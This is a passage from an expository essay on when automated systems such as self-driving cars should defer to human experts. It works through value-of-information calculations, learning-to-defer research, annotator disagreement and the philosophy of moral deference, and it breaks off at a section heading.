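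All of these figures assume a perfect answer. Suppose instead that the car has a second sensor that is right 80% of the time, for boxes and people alike. If the sensor reports a box, the chance of a person falls from 5% to 1.3%. Driving on is the better choice only below 1%, so the car stops whatever the sensor reports, and the sensor is worth nothing. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, a report of a box lowers the chance to 0.6%. The car can then drive on when the sensor reports a box, which makes the sensor worth 3.6 points.

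MacAskill and colleagues apply the same method to a moral question, which they believe nobody had done before. The head of a foundation can give $10 million either to a malaria charity, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy life, or to a campaign to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that freeing hens has no value, but gives 1% credence to a view on which the campaign would be worth 3.8 million such years. The campaign's expected value is therefore 38,000 years, and she should choose the malaria charity. Learning the truth about hens would be worth 0.01 × (3,800,000 - 100,000) = 37,000 healthy years. The malaria charity could provide that many for $3.7 million, so she should be willing to pay up to that amount for the answer.

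Some of the numbers are invented, and she can't buy a certain answer. The calculation still gives a reason to spend money researching a moral question before spending it on a cause, even when one answer looks very unlikely.

### Make one option slightly better

An operator who has never thought about stalled trucks cannot supply the scores these calculations need, but an engineer can still offer the operator choices and see which ones they pick. The *small-improvement argument*, which philosophers make about such choices, can serve as a test of whether two options are equally good.

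Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* gives an example with desserts. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier. If the pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet. But the person tastes both again and still finds neither tastier, so the original desserts were not equally tasty. According to Chang, the statistician Leonard Savage used related premises in 1954 as a behavioural test to distinguish preference from indifference.

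In the truck case, the engineer could make waiting slightly better, for example by raising its speed score from 0 to 0.1 because the truck's driver has promised to hurry. An operator who puts weights of 0.32 on speed, 0.4 on safety and 0.28 on legality gave both actions 6.8 points before, and should now prefer to wait. An operator torn between A and B will be no closer to a decision, because waiting rises only from 8 to 8.02 under A and from 4 to 4.06 under B. Waiting still scores higher under A, and crossing still scores higher under B.

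If the operator still can't choose, the test shows that the options were not equal, but it doesn't show why the operator is stuck. Ignorance alone can have the same effect. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability*, describe two carrots, one of which is locked in a safe. Nobody outside can tell which is longer, and adding a millimetre to the other carrot would not help. Yet either one carrot is longer or they are the same length.

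Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* summarises a similar reply that Donald Regan made in 1989. Regan held that a fully rational person would never be justified in concluding both that neither dessert is better and that the cream makes no difference to this. He thought she should conclude only that she is uncertain how the desserts compare.

Nicolas Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) claims that the argument cannot distinguish incomparable options from options whose ranking is indeterminate because "better than" is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes related objections to Wasserman and Gustafsson. Gustafsson and Espinoza jointly claimed that the argument's two main premises conflict. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that changing one premise avoids the conflict.

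Vagueness and ignorance may even be the same thing. *Epistemicism* is the theory that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know, such as a precise number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Flanigan and Halstead argue that if epistemicism is true and the hard cases are cases of vagueness, the options do have a ranking, and people think there is none because they don't know it. They don't defend either assumption. If both hold, an operator could face a question whose correct answer no inquiry will ever reveal.

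Raleigh questions whether the test shows even that the options are unequal. That conclusion depends on *transitivity*: if the pie with cream is better than the plain pie, and the plain pie is as good as the sorbet, then the pie with cream is better than the sorbet. Someone who instead assumes *completeness*, which means that either one of two options is better or they are equal, can draw the opposite conclusion. Neither the plain pie nor the sorbet is better, so they are equal and transitivity fails. The tasting doesn't favour either conclusion. Raleigh also cites a study by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that most people would violate transitivity in such cases. A real operator's choices are therefore weak evidence about whether they consider two options equal.

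Chang has two replies to the claim that ignorance explains every hard choice. First, people have authority over some questions, such as what tastes better to them right now, so they are not missing any information when neither of two desserts tastes better. Second, careful deliberation seems to make sense in a hard choice between, say, two careers, but if the relevant considerations were always out of reach, people might as well flip a coin. She accepts in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (2012) that these replies are not conclusive. The argument from taste also has limited use for the truck, because a company may have authority over how much it dislikes delay but not over how much a traffic law matters to everyone else on the road.

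Behaviour alone therefore cannot reveal the cause. The engineer has to give the operator the missing facts, including any policy already on file, and see whether the operator can then choose. The behavioural test is also useless on a car that maximises expected value, because such a car assigns a value to every action, however little information it has. It can always choose, so its choices cannot show that a ranking is missing.

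### Facts that dissolve a conflict and facts that create one

The car behind the truck may lack a relevant fact even with a clear view. If the local law has an exception for passing disabled vehicles, crossing scores 10 on legality instead of 0, and its total is 9.6 under weighting A and 9.7 under weighting B. Both weightings then favour crossing, and a lawyer could confirm whether the exception exists. The full-information test should therefore include open questions about the law, the operator's policies and the passenger's wishes, as well as what a camera could show.

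It should also include other possible actions. Suppose a side street scores 8 on speed and 10 on both safety and legality. It totals 9.6 under A and 8.8 under B, which is better than waiting or crossing under either, so once the car finds it, nobody has to choose between A and B.

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, have a general account of such cases. They build on the work of Damm and colleagues and distinguish conflicts that exist from conflicts that an agent only believes in. In a conflict that is only believed, some solution would satisfy everyone, but the agent doesn't know of it. The remedy is to improve the agent's beliefs, through better sensors, a better model of the world or messages from other road users. (They use "value conflict" more broadly, for any situation in which every option compromises some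 value, so a trade-off with a known weighting counts as well.)

A real conflict can also go unnoticed. In their example, a car aims to save time and to avoid causing cyclists discomfort. It overtakes closely and frightens them, but it registers no conflict because it cannot detect their discomfort. The full-information test would fail here if the engineer had only the car's list of open questions, because that list would not include whether the cyclists are frightened.

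Rakow and colleagues suggest three possible repairs: teach the car to recognise discomfort, forbid close overtaking, or give saving time a lower priority. A car that can detect the cyclist's fear must still decide how much time to give up to prevent it. If nobody has ranked saving time against preventing fear, detecting the fear exposes a value conflict. To find such cases after a car is on the road, they propose letting people report behaviour that bothered them and comparing the reports with the car's logs. If the car recorded only speed and distance, the cause may stay hidden, since the cyclist may have minded the splashing water or the noise. Their paper is a design proposal and reports no trials showing how many hidden conflicts this would catch.

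### Labels that contain a judgement

Some questions look factual because a classifier answers them. A moderation system may estimate the chance that a comment is "toxic", and a security robot may estimate the chance that a visitor is "threatening". Both words combine a description with a negative judgment. A score of 0.5 for "toxic" could mean that the system misinterpreted a slang word, or that half the people who labelled similar comments considered them harmless jokes.

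An engineer can try to separate the two by replacing the label with plainer questions. For the comment, the engineer could ask what the slang means, whether the writer knows the person addressed, and how that person took it. If the answers settle whether the comment is toxic, the system lacked a fact. If the raters agree on all the answers and still disagree about the label, they disagree about what the platform should tolerate. Training the system on more of their labels would only make it better at predicting the disagreement.

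The security robot can face perceptual uncertainty and value conflict at once. A visitor is shouting two metres from a receptionist and holding either a phone or a knife. A better camera could identify the object, but if it is a phone, someone still has to decide whether shouting at that distance counts as threatening. That means weighing the receptionist's fear against the harm of treating an angry but harmless visitor as a danger.

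Some disputes over a label come from neither perceptual uncertainty nor value conflict. Flanigan and Halstead point out that two soldiers may seem impossible to rank for bravery only because people don't understand the concept of bravery well enough. Thinking more about the concept could help, without new facts or a change in anyone's values. In a borderline case, even full information and a complete grasp of the word would leave the answer open, so two raters with the same facts and values could disagree about how to label a mildly rude comment.

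An operator can end the uncertainty by defining the label. A minimum passing distance, for example, turns "too close to the cyclist" into something a sensor can measure. But choosing the distance is a decision about values, and a later engineer may mistake the number in the software for a technical setting. The definition can also leave out what mattered, such as the splashing water.

### Thresholds that contain a weighting

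The same can happen to a confidence threshold. Suppose an engineer lets the car drive over any shape it classifies as an empty box with at least 95% confidence. That threshold matches the break-even score of -200 from the first example, so the engineer has treated hitting a person as only twenty times as bad as a brief stop, perhaps without noticing. With the original score of -1000, the threshold should be 99%.

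Rakow and colleagues describe a car with several such settings. Its driver accepts a journey up to 20% longer than planned, and the car asks for instructions once it is 85% confident that the journey will exceed this limit. The 20% is openly a preference, and the 85% may reflect one too, although it looks like a technical setting. If the engineer chose it to minimise expected harm, they treated a needless question as nearly six times as bad as a missed one (0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7). A driver who hates delays and doesn't mind questions would want a much lower threshold.

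This creates a difficulty for the definition of value conflict, which requires that the agent know the relevant facts. Chang's *Hard Choices* says that how sure an agent must be to count as knowing them depends on what is at stake. Someone on the way to work who is fairly sure they switched off the kitchen lights need not turn back, but the same confidence would not be enough if they were wondering whether they had left a baby in a parked car. Two people who disagree about the stakes can therefore disagree about whether 97% confidence settles the facts.

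Thresholds can also make the tests contradict each other. Suppose the shape is either an empty box or, with probability 0.05, a sleeping cat. Everyone agrees that the car should stop for a cat and drive over a box. Stopping scores -10. Under one weighting, hitting the cat scores -100, so driving on has an expected value of -5 and the car should drive on. Under another, hitting the cat scores -1000, so driving on has an expected value of -50 and the car should stop.

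The full-information test, in which the engineer supposes that every fact is known, shows no value conflict. If the engineer instead keeps the 5% chance and changes the weighting, the best action changes. Both results are correct, because people who agree about every outcome can still disagree about how much risk to take. A clear look at the object would end the dispute and is worth 9.5 points. If the weightings are equally likely, a ruling on how much the cat matters is worth 2.5 points before the look and nothing after it. A car that cannot get a better look therefore needs the ruling, despite the result of the full-information test.

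### Which question to ask first

The case of the truck that hides the oncoming lane combines perceptual uncertainty with value conflict. The online series *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* set out to explain how to handle moral and factual uncertainty together because its author could find no explicit account of it. To work through the truck case, suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a bus is coming, and that crossing into its path scores -100 on safety and 0 on the other goals.

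| | Lane empty (0.8) | Bus coming (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, under A | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, under B | 4 | 4 |
| Cross, under A | 5.6 | -40 |
| Cross, under B | 8.7 | -30 |

If A and B are equally likely, waiting averages 6 points and crossing averages -1.28, so the car waits. A clear view of the lane is worth 0.92 points. A ruling between A and B is worth nothing by itself, because even under B the car should not cross blind. But if the car looks first and finds the lane empty, the ruling is worth 1.2. Both answers together are worth 1.88, about twice the sum of their separate values. An engineer who calculated the value of each answer separately would wrongly conclude that the case involves no value conflict.

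If both questions are worth asking, the best order depends on how much time and effort each takes. Let *L* be the time and effort of looking and *R* that of getting a ruling.

- If the car looks first, it needs a ruling only when the lane is empty, so the average cost is *L* + 0.8*R*.
- If it asks for a ruling first, it needs to look only when the answer is B, so the average cost is *R* + 0.5*L*.

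Looking first has the lower average penalty if *L* is less than 0.4*R*. Suppose a ruling carries a penalty of 1 point (*R* = 1). If the car only has to roll back a little to see past the truck (*L* = 0.2), the average penalty is 1.0 for looking first and 1.1 for asking first. If it has to edge out into the oncoming lane (*L* = 0.8), the average penalty is 1.6 for looking first and 1.4 for asking first.

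Settling the facts first also helps the operator interpret the answer correctly. A remote assistant who has to rule while the lane is hidden may answer "wait" because a bus might be coming. If the operator records this as a ruling against crossing solid lines, the fleet will wait behind trucks even when the road is clear. Asking before the facts are settled is safer if the question states what to assume, as in "If the lane is empty, may the car cross?"

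A ruling may also apply to many cases, while the car has to look again at every truck. If one ruling covers fifty similar trucks, asking loses only 0.02 points per truck, and asking first loses fewer points overall unless each look loses less than 0.008. The operator should therefore settle the ranking for everyday situations before the cars meet them, so that each car looks only when the ranking makes the fact relevant.

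Settling the facts first wastes time when no possible answer would change the action. Damm and colleagues describe a version of their highway example in which driving slowly meets car A's goals. Its radar and lidar still give conflicting speeds for car B, but A can stay in its lane until B has passed, whichever sensor is right.

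## Learning to defer, and what its methods assume

The tests described so far require an engineer to list the open facts and the acceptable weightings for each kind of case. An operator with thousands of past cases could instead train software to predict when a person will do better than the car. *Learning to defer* means training a model together with a rule for choosing which cases go to an expert. The method suits the case of the shape on the road, where there is a correct answer to learn, but it is much less clear what the software would learn in the case of the stalled truck.

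### Chow's rule

Learning to defer grew out of a rule that C. K. Chow developed in papers from 1957 and 1970 for models that may decline to answer. Suppose a model's best guess is right with probability *p*. An error carries a loss of *E*, asking carries a loss of *A*, and a correct answer carries no loss.

- If the model answers, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *E*.
- If it asks, the cost is *A*.

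Asking is better when (1 − *p*) × *E* is greater than *A*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *A*/*E*. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. A model that is 70% sure should ask, and one that is 80% sure should answer.

The threshold depends only on the two costs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the model therefore only has to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

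Cases below the threshold can be of two kinds, which roughly match aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the term *ambiguity rejection* for kinds of input whose correct label is unclear, and *novelty rejection* for inputs where the model had little or no similar training data.

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) derives a version of the rule with a separate penalty for each kind of error, which the shape example needs. Stopping for a box loses 10 points compared with driving on, while hitting a person loses 990 compared with stopping. If the car is 95% sure the shape is a box, the expected loss is 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 points for driving on and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 for stopping. The car should therefore stop if it can't ask, and ask if asking loses less than 9.5 points. If every error had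 the same penalty, the car would drive on, because 95% is above the 75% threshold. The 9.5-point limit is the value of information from the previous section, calculated in a different way.

### Experts who make mistakes

Chow's rule applies the same penalty for deferring, whoever answers and whatever the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* to correct this. One of their examples is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on the kind that lacks pigment. The model should answer despite its low confidence if the doctor is even worse at spotting that kind, and it should defer more cases of another illness to the doctor if the doctor knows that illness well.

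Their *deferral loss* is the sum of the model's losses on the cases it keeps, the expert's losses on the cases it hands over, and any fixed penalty for asking. They proved that if the expert's loss is the same on every case, this is equivalent to the older approach with a constant penalty. In their experiments, deferring improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system, even with a biased or inconsistent expert. They had to simulate the experts because real data on people's decisions were hard to obtain.

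Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived the optimal rule for when to defer in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If there is no penalty for asking, the model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right about that kind of case as the model's best guess. If there is a penalty, the expert's probability of being right must exceed the model's by at least the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error.

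Suppose the model is right with probability 0.7 and the expert with probability 0.9, and an error carries a loss of 1. If the model decides the case itself, the expected loss is 0.30.

| Cost of asking | Keep the case | Ask an expert who never errs | Ask an expert who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
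| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

A model that is 70% sure should defer to the fallible expert only if the penalty for asking is at most 0.20. At a penalty of 0.25, Chow's threshold is 75%, so the model would ask, but it should keep the case once the expert's errors are counted.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so the model has to learn them. Training improves a model through many small adjustments, but a count of errors changes in jumps and gives those adjustments no direction. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute for the error count:

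1. Collect past cases, each with its input, the correct label and the expert's answer.
2. Add an extra class called "defer" to the possible labels.
3. Have the model divide a total share of 1 among all the classes.
4. For each case, add a penalty of −log(share of the correct label). If the expert was right, also add −log(share of "defer").
5. On a new case, choose the class with the largest share.

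If two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert is right 90% of the time, the ideal shares are 0.7/1.9, 0.3/1.9 and 0.9/1.9, or about 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. "Defer" has the largest share, so the model defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be about 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model would answer. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising the surrogate gives the optimal rule, provided the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

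Mozannar and Sontag show that an easier method, training the model alone and then comparing its confidence with the expert's, can fail when the model is simple. In their example, the data contain two groups and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A model that can only draw a straight boundary classifies neither group well when trained on all the data. Training the model and the deferral rule together allows the model to specialise in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert.

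### Several experts, small budgets and tired reviewers

An operator can usually ask more than one person. The optimal rule then defers to the expert most likely to be right about the case, provided that expert is more likely to be right than the model's best guess. Software trained to follow this rule might learn to send unclear shapes to a remote assistant and questions about traffic law to a lawyer.

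*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) explains why training a model to defer is harder than stating the rule. The direct extension to several experts adds one "defer" class per expert and rewards every expert who was right. If six of eight experts are right about an example, that example counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. The model therefore concentrates on cases where the experts agree, which tend to be easy. One attempted fix rewards only the correct expert with the highest score, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts and can shut out an expert who specializes in rare cases.

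Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's accuracy separately. In a simulation with a rare specialist, their method chose the specialist with probability 0.994 on cases that other experts could also answer, while the repair never chose it. Their results on real data are less one-sided. On a forest-cover data set with five other models as experts, the whole system had 93.4% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for its classifier alone, so deferring seems to have reduced accuracy slightly.

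Experts also differ in cost. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) let the cost depend on both the expert and the case, and cover the situation where the predictor is already fixed. An operator that buys its perception software could then train only the part that chooses whom to ask. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, study a chain of increasingly expensive models. The costs add up because a case that reaches the last model has already passed through all the others.

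Training can take a lot of expert time. The standard procedure needs every expert's answer to every training example, so five experts and 10,000 images require 50,000 answers. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) pick one expert at random for each example and are more likely to query that expert when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. They matched the standard procedure's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries. Their method assumes the correct labels are known, so it queries experts only to find out which of them are right.

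An expert's accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule depend on the expert's position in a sequence of cases and the expert's recent record. They tested it on small photographs, with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The version that used the expert's record improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer.

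Most of that gain came from the pattern over time, since removing all feedback about the expert lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. But the software gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only for cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it cannot detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

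These methods assume that the expert changes while the correct answers stay the same. If the company reverses its policy on solid lines, reviewers who follow the new policy will disagree with the old labels, so their measured accuracy will fall. The software will then defer to them less, although this is when it most needs their answers.

### The missing label

All of these methods require a correct label that exists independently of the expert's answer. Someone can get that label for the shape by walking over and looking, but the operator may have only other people's opinions to go on for the truck.

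Suppose three reviewers watch a recording of the truck that clearly shows the empty lane. Two say crossing was acceptable and one says it was not. The model's confidence that "acceptable" is the majority view is 0.8, and there is no penalty for asking.

| What counts as correct | Chance that a random reviewer is right | Chance that the model is right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's answer | 67% | 80% | The model keeps the case |
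| The answer of the person asked | 100% | 60% | The model defers |

The 60% is the chance that the model's answer matches a random reviewer's, or 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3, if the split is two to one whichever side has the majority. Both rows use the same model and the same three opinions. Collecting more opinions would not show which row to use, because that depends on what the operator decides the software should get right.

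Either choice assumes something about the reviewers' reliability. If the person asked is always counted as right, the operator can't use these scores to discover that reviewers are answering carelessly. Always counting the majority as right makes a dissenter wrong even if they are the only one of the three who knows the traffic law.

Published experiments make this choice too. In one test, Mou and colleagues used 24,783 tweets that people had labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They counted the simulated moderator's answer as right when it matched the label in the data set. A real moderator who drew the line between offensive and hateful elsewhere would count as inaccurate, and if they gradually became stricter, the method would treat the change as drift.

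Disagreement alone does not show that a label is missing. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that annotators also disagree about medical images and about which object a picture shows. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines (*noise*) from disagreement caused by the nature of the task (*signal*), and places tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity. Raters may also understand the question differently, and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can then have several "correct" ratings. For example, if one reviewer takes "acceptable" to mean legal and another takes it to mean safe, a clearer question could end the disagreement.

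*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what annotators believe the label should be from how consistently they express that belief. An operator could check consistency by showing reviewers the same recording again a month later. Reviewers who change their answers are adding noise. A repeated answer probably reflects a settled view, but that view could still be factually wrong, because a reviewer can misread a dark recording the same way both times.

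### Predicting the split, or naming a person

One fix is to train the model to predict how reviewers' answers will divide. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes several such methods, which keep information that a single majority label discards. For the truck, the model would output "two thirds acceptable". This shows the operator that reviewers disagree, but the car still has to wait or cross. The disagreement also limits how accurate any model can be, because no single answer can match a randomly chosen reviewer more than two thirds of the time.

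A two-to-one split among three reviewers is weak evidence of how divided the whole pool is. If opinion in the pool is evenly divided, three random reviewers will split this way 75% of the time. If nine in ten people hold the same view, three random reviewers will still split this way 27% of the time.

Other researchers predict each annotator's answer separately, so a model can defer to a named person. If the operator defines the correct label for solid-line questions as whatever its safety director would say, the director is always right. The loss from deferring to the director is then constant, and the optimal rule becomes Chow's rule again. If that loss is a quarter of the loss from an error, the model should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure of the director's answer.

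The remote assistants are fallible experts again, because they can be wrong about what the director thinks. For example, the model might be 80% sure of the director's answer, while an assistant agrees with the director 85% of the time.

| | Expected errors | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the case | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Ask an assistant | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Ask the director | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

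The question should go to the director. If the director is busy and asking them costs 0.18, it should go to an assistant.

This repair makes the mathematics work again only because someone has chosen the director. The director must also have a view or be able to form one. If they consider the options incomparable and pick one arbitrarily each time, the model will learn to predict arbitrary picks. The deferral loss also applies a penalty to each truck separately, even when one ruling covers many, so the model will defer for a ruling too rarely unless the operator spreads the penalty across the trucks that the ruling covers.

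### Clarifying instead of deferring

The deferral loss treats the expert's answer as the final decision, whereas the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* defines clarification as leaving the agent in control. A remote assistant who takes over the decision about the truck has to judge the lane, the law and the company's priorities. If the car instead asks whether it may cross provided the lane is empty, it can check the lane itself.

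The survey describes a method in which the agent estimates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants, then asks the best one if the expected reduction is worth the interruption. If the passenger wants to stop at "the entrance" and the building has two equally likely doors, asking which one removes 1 bit of uncertainty. But bits don't measure the stakes. A 5% chance that a shape is a person amounts to only 0.286 bits, yet a mistake there is far worse than stopping at the wrong door. An agent choosing between questions should therefore compare their value of information.

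The survey also cites a rule by Matsnev (2026), under which an agent asks the user when its uncertainty comes mainly from ambiguity rather than ignorance. As with the two doors, only the user can say what an ambiguous request means. If the agent lacks a fact, the user may not know it either.

That advice is sensible for unclear instructions but doesn't work for the car. A picture too dark to interpret and a truck that human drivers handled in different ways can both register as ambiguity. The car has to identify what is ambiguous before it can choose whom to ask, because the passenger can't make the picture clearer and has no authority to set the fleet's policy on solid lines.

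Whether deferring helps also depends on timing. Suppose two cars each have a 30% chance of a bad outcome. One is waiting behind the truck and the other is already in the oncoming lane. Asking a question might help the waiting car, but the other has to act before anyone can reply. A risk threshold treats the two the same. The survey therefore favours estimating the *intervention advantage*, which is how much a step such as asking or stopping would improve the outcome from the agent's current position. Chow's rule is the special case in which the only possible step is to abstain and abstaining always has the same payoff.

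### Decomposing uncertainty at the moment of deferral

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) built timing into the deferral rule in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*. At each step of a treatment, their system compares handing over to the clinician now with waiting one more step, and allows for later handovers in both cases. It defers if the probability that waiting is worse exceeds a threshold. In one test on records of HIV patients, the system averaged an outcome score of 14.8 while deferring 34% of the time. The automated policy alone scored 5.8. The expert policy scored 14.1, which is too close to the system's score to tell which did better.

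When the system defers, it also shows the clinician where its uncertainty about the outcome comes from. It splits the variance of the predicted outcome (rather than the entropy, used earlier for image labels) into a part due to its imperfect model of the patient and a part due to randomness in how the patient responds. At the first deferral in a simulated diabetes case, the total variance was 3,418, of which 34, or 1%, came from the imperfect model. A clinician could conclude that more data would hardly help and that the choice of treatment at that moment mattered more. The model's true share may be larger, because Joshi and colleagues used a single estimate of some of its parameters.

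Modelling uncertainty can matter a great deal, depending on the task. When Joshi and colleagues removed it from the deferral rule, the score in the HIV test fell from 14.8 to 9.3, but the diabetes score hardly changed.

The decomposition helps the person who takes over decide whether to look for more evidence. It cannot reveal a value conflict, because both parts describe the variance of a single outcome score that someone fixed in advance. If a doctor and a patient disagree about how to weigh a lower viral load against side effects, neither part increases. For the truck with a clear view, the variance is zero under both weighting A and weighting B, although the best action differs between them. To detect such a conflict, an engineer would have to run the deferral calculation under each acceptable weighting and send the person a question about the ranking whenever the recommended actions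 differ.

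## Who is entitled to answer: deference on facts and on values

When weightings A and B recommend different actions behind the truck, the car must refer the question of ranking to someone. An agent can have three grounds for deferring to a person. The person may be more likely than the agent to be right, the preferences at stake may be theirs, or they may hold *legitimate authority*, meaning that the people affected have reason to accept their right to decide. A legislature has such authority over traffic law, and a company has it over how its fleet behaves within that law.

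### Three grounds for deferring

When the question is what the shape on the road is, only the accuracy of the answer matters. A passer-by who can see behind the box is a better source than the head of the company, and a passenger's wish to get moving doesn't affect what the object is. The operator can choose who answers, but that person can still be wrong, as the remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin.

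The truck is more complicated.

| Ground | The shape | The stalled truck |
|---|---|---|
| Likelier to be right | Anyone with a better view | A lawyer, on what the law says. On the ranking itself, someone with better judgement, if there is a correct ranking |
| Their preferences are at stake | Irrelevant to what the object is | The passenger, on how much the delay matters. Other road users, on the risk to them |
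| Legitimate authority | Can choose who answers | The operator, within the law |

A passenger who is in no hurry can tell the car so, which lowers the weight it gives to speed and may resolve the conflict. But even a late passenger cannot waive the rule against crossing the solid line, because that rule protects people outside the car.

The reasons to stop deferring are different for facts and for values. Evidence that an assistant often misreads images is a reason to doubt their answer about the shape. The car should still follow the operator's ruling on solid lines unless the operator had no right to make it.

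The grounds for deferring also differ in whether a good prediction can replace the answer. If the car can predict a passenger's preference almost perfectly, asking adds little. But being 95% sure that the safety director would approve is not the same as having approval, just as a clerk who is sure the manager would sign a cheque is not allowed to sign it for the manager. So a model that predicts the director's answers can stand in for the director only if the director, or someone above them, has agreed to that.

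### Whether to take a moral verdict on trust

Accuracy is the hardest of these grounds to apply to values. Suppose someone says that a 1% rise in sales tax would raise a certain amount of money. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, Hills (2015) thinks you should believe them once you have checked that they know the subject. If they add that the rise would be morally wrong, she thinks you should ask for their reasons and make up your own mind, even if you consider them reliable.

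The philosopher Sarah McGrath presented this contrast as a puzzle in 2011. Relying on someone else's moral judgment seems odder than relying on a geographer. But if there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, some people should be better than others at finding them, and relying on those people should seem no odder than relying on a geographer.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains why McGrath limits the puzzle to *pure* moral deference, where neither person knows more of the relevant facts or is thinking more clearly. This excludes asking a friend which charity saves the most lives per dollar, because the answer is factual, and asking a colleague to suggest a grade for a student who has disrupted your class all term, because the colleague is less biased. In a pure case, a man might slap someone at a seminar and offer as his only defence that a moral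 expert told him he could.

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) explains the oddity by arguing that a bare verdict doesn't provide *moral understanding*, which she describes as a grasp of why something is right or wrong. This understanding consists of abilities, such as explaining the verdict in your own words and reaching the right one in a similar case. People usually have to develop these abilities through practice, as they do when learning to ride a bicycle. Hills also argues that an action is morally worthy only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody said it was right has done the right thing, but the action lacks moral worth.

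Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people rely on moral advice all the time and are right to. In one example, a couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They may know exactly how the parents would react and still not know whether the request is fair. They have good reasons to trust a friend, since their own interests may bias them and the friend may be better at judging fairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. If they rethink the question after hearing the advice, the same bias could affect their answer again.

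Sliwa argues that it is morally worthy to seek reliable advice because you want to do the right thing. If the action that follows is less than fully worthy, she attributes this to the ignorance that made the advice necessary. Hills partly agrees. She accepts that people with poor judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, although she considers this less than ideal.

McGrath also doubted that anyone can reliably identify moral experts, because checking their answers requires using one's own moral judgement. Sliwa answers that people can't check their own moral judgement independently either, so the problem gives them no reason to prefer their own judgement. People also believe eyewitnesses, though no one can test another person's eyesight without relying on their own senses. Yet McGrath herself defends deference to others as a source of moral knowledge in a project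 listed by ACLS (2014), a US organisation that supports humanities research. According to Ceri's review of her 2019 book *Moral Knowledge*, the book's working hypothesis is that any source of empirical knowledge can also be a source of moral knowledge.

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, holds that deferring to a moral expert can even be a duty. The abstract, *Moral Deference*, bases this on a requirement to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. It also suggests that deferring still feels wrong because the emotions that go with moral judgement respond to the particular thing that is good or bad, and someone who has only another person's word has nothing particular to respond to. Enoch's argument depends on moral uncertainty affecting what people ought to do, so anyone who agrees with Harman that it usually doesn't will reject the duty.

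Even Sliwa thinks there is a limit to trusting other people's moral judgments. If thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, someone who believes whichever friend they ask would have believed the opposite after asking a friend who disagreed. Facts can raise the same problem. When two experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet, its owner can't settle the question by picking one of them to believe. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* objects that controversy can't explain every case, because it also seems odd to rely on someone else's word that torturing babies is wrong, which is uncontroversial. Sliwa would say it's odd that the person doesn't already know this. The paper's own explanation is that people are wary of deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than they are.

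### What carries over to an agent acting for someone else

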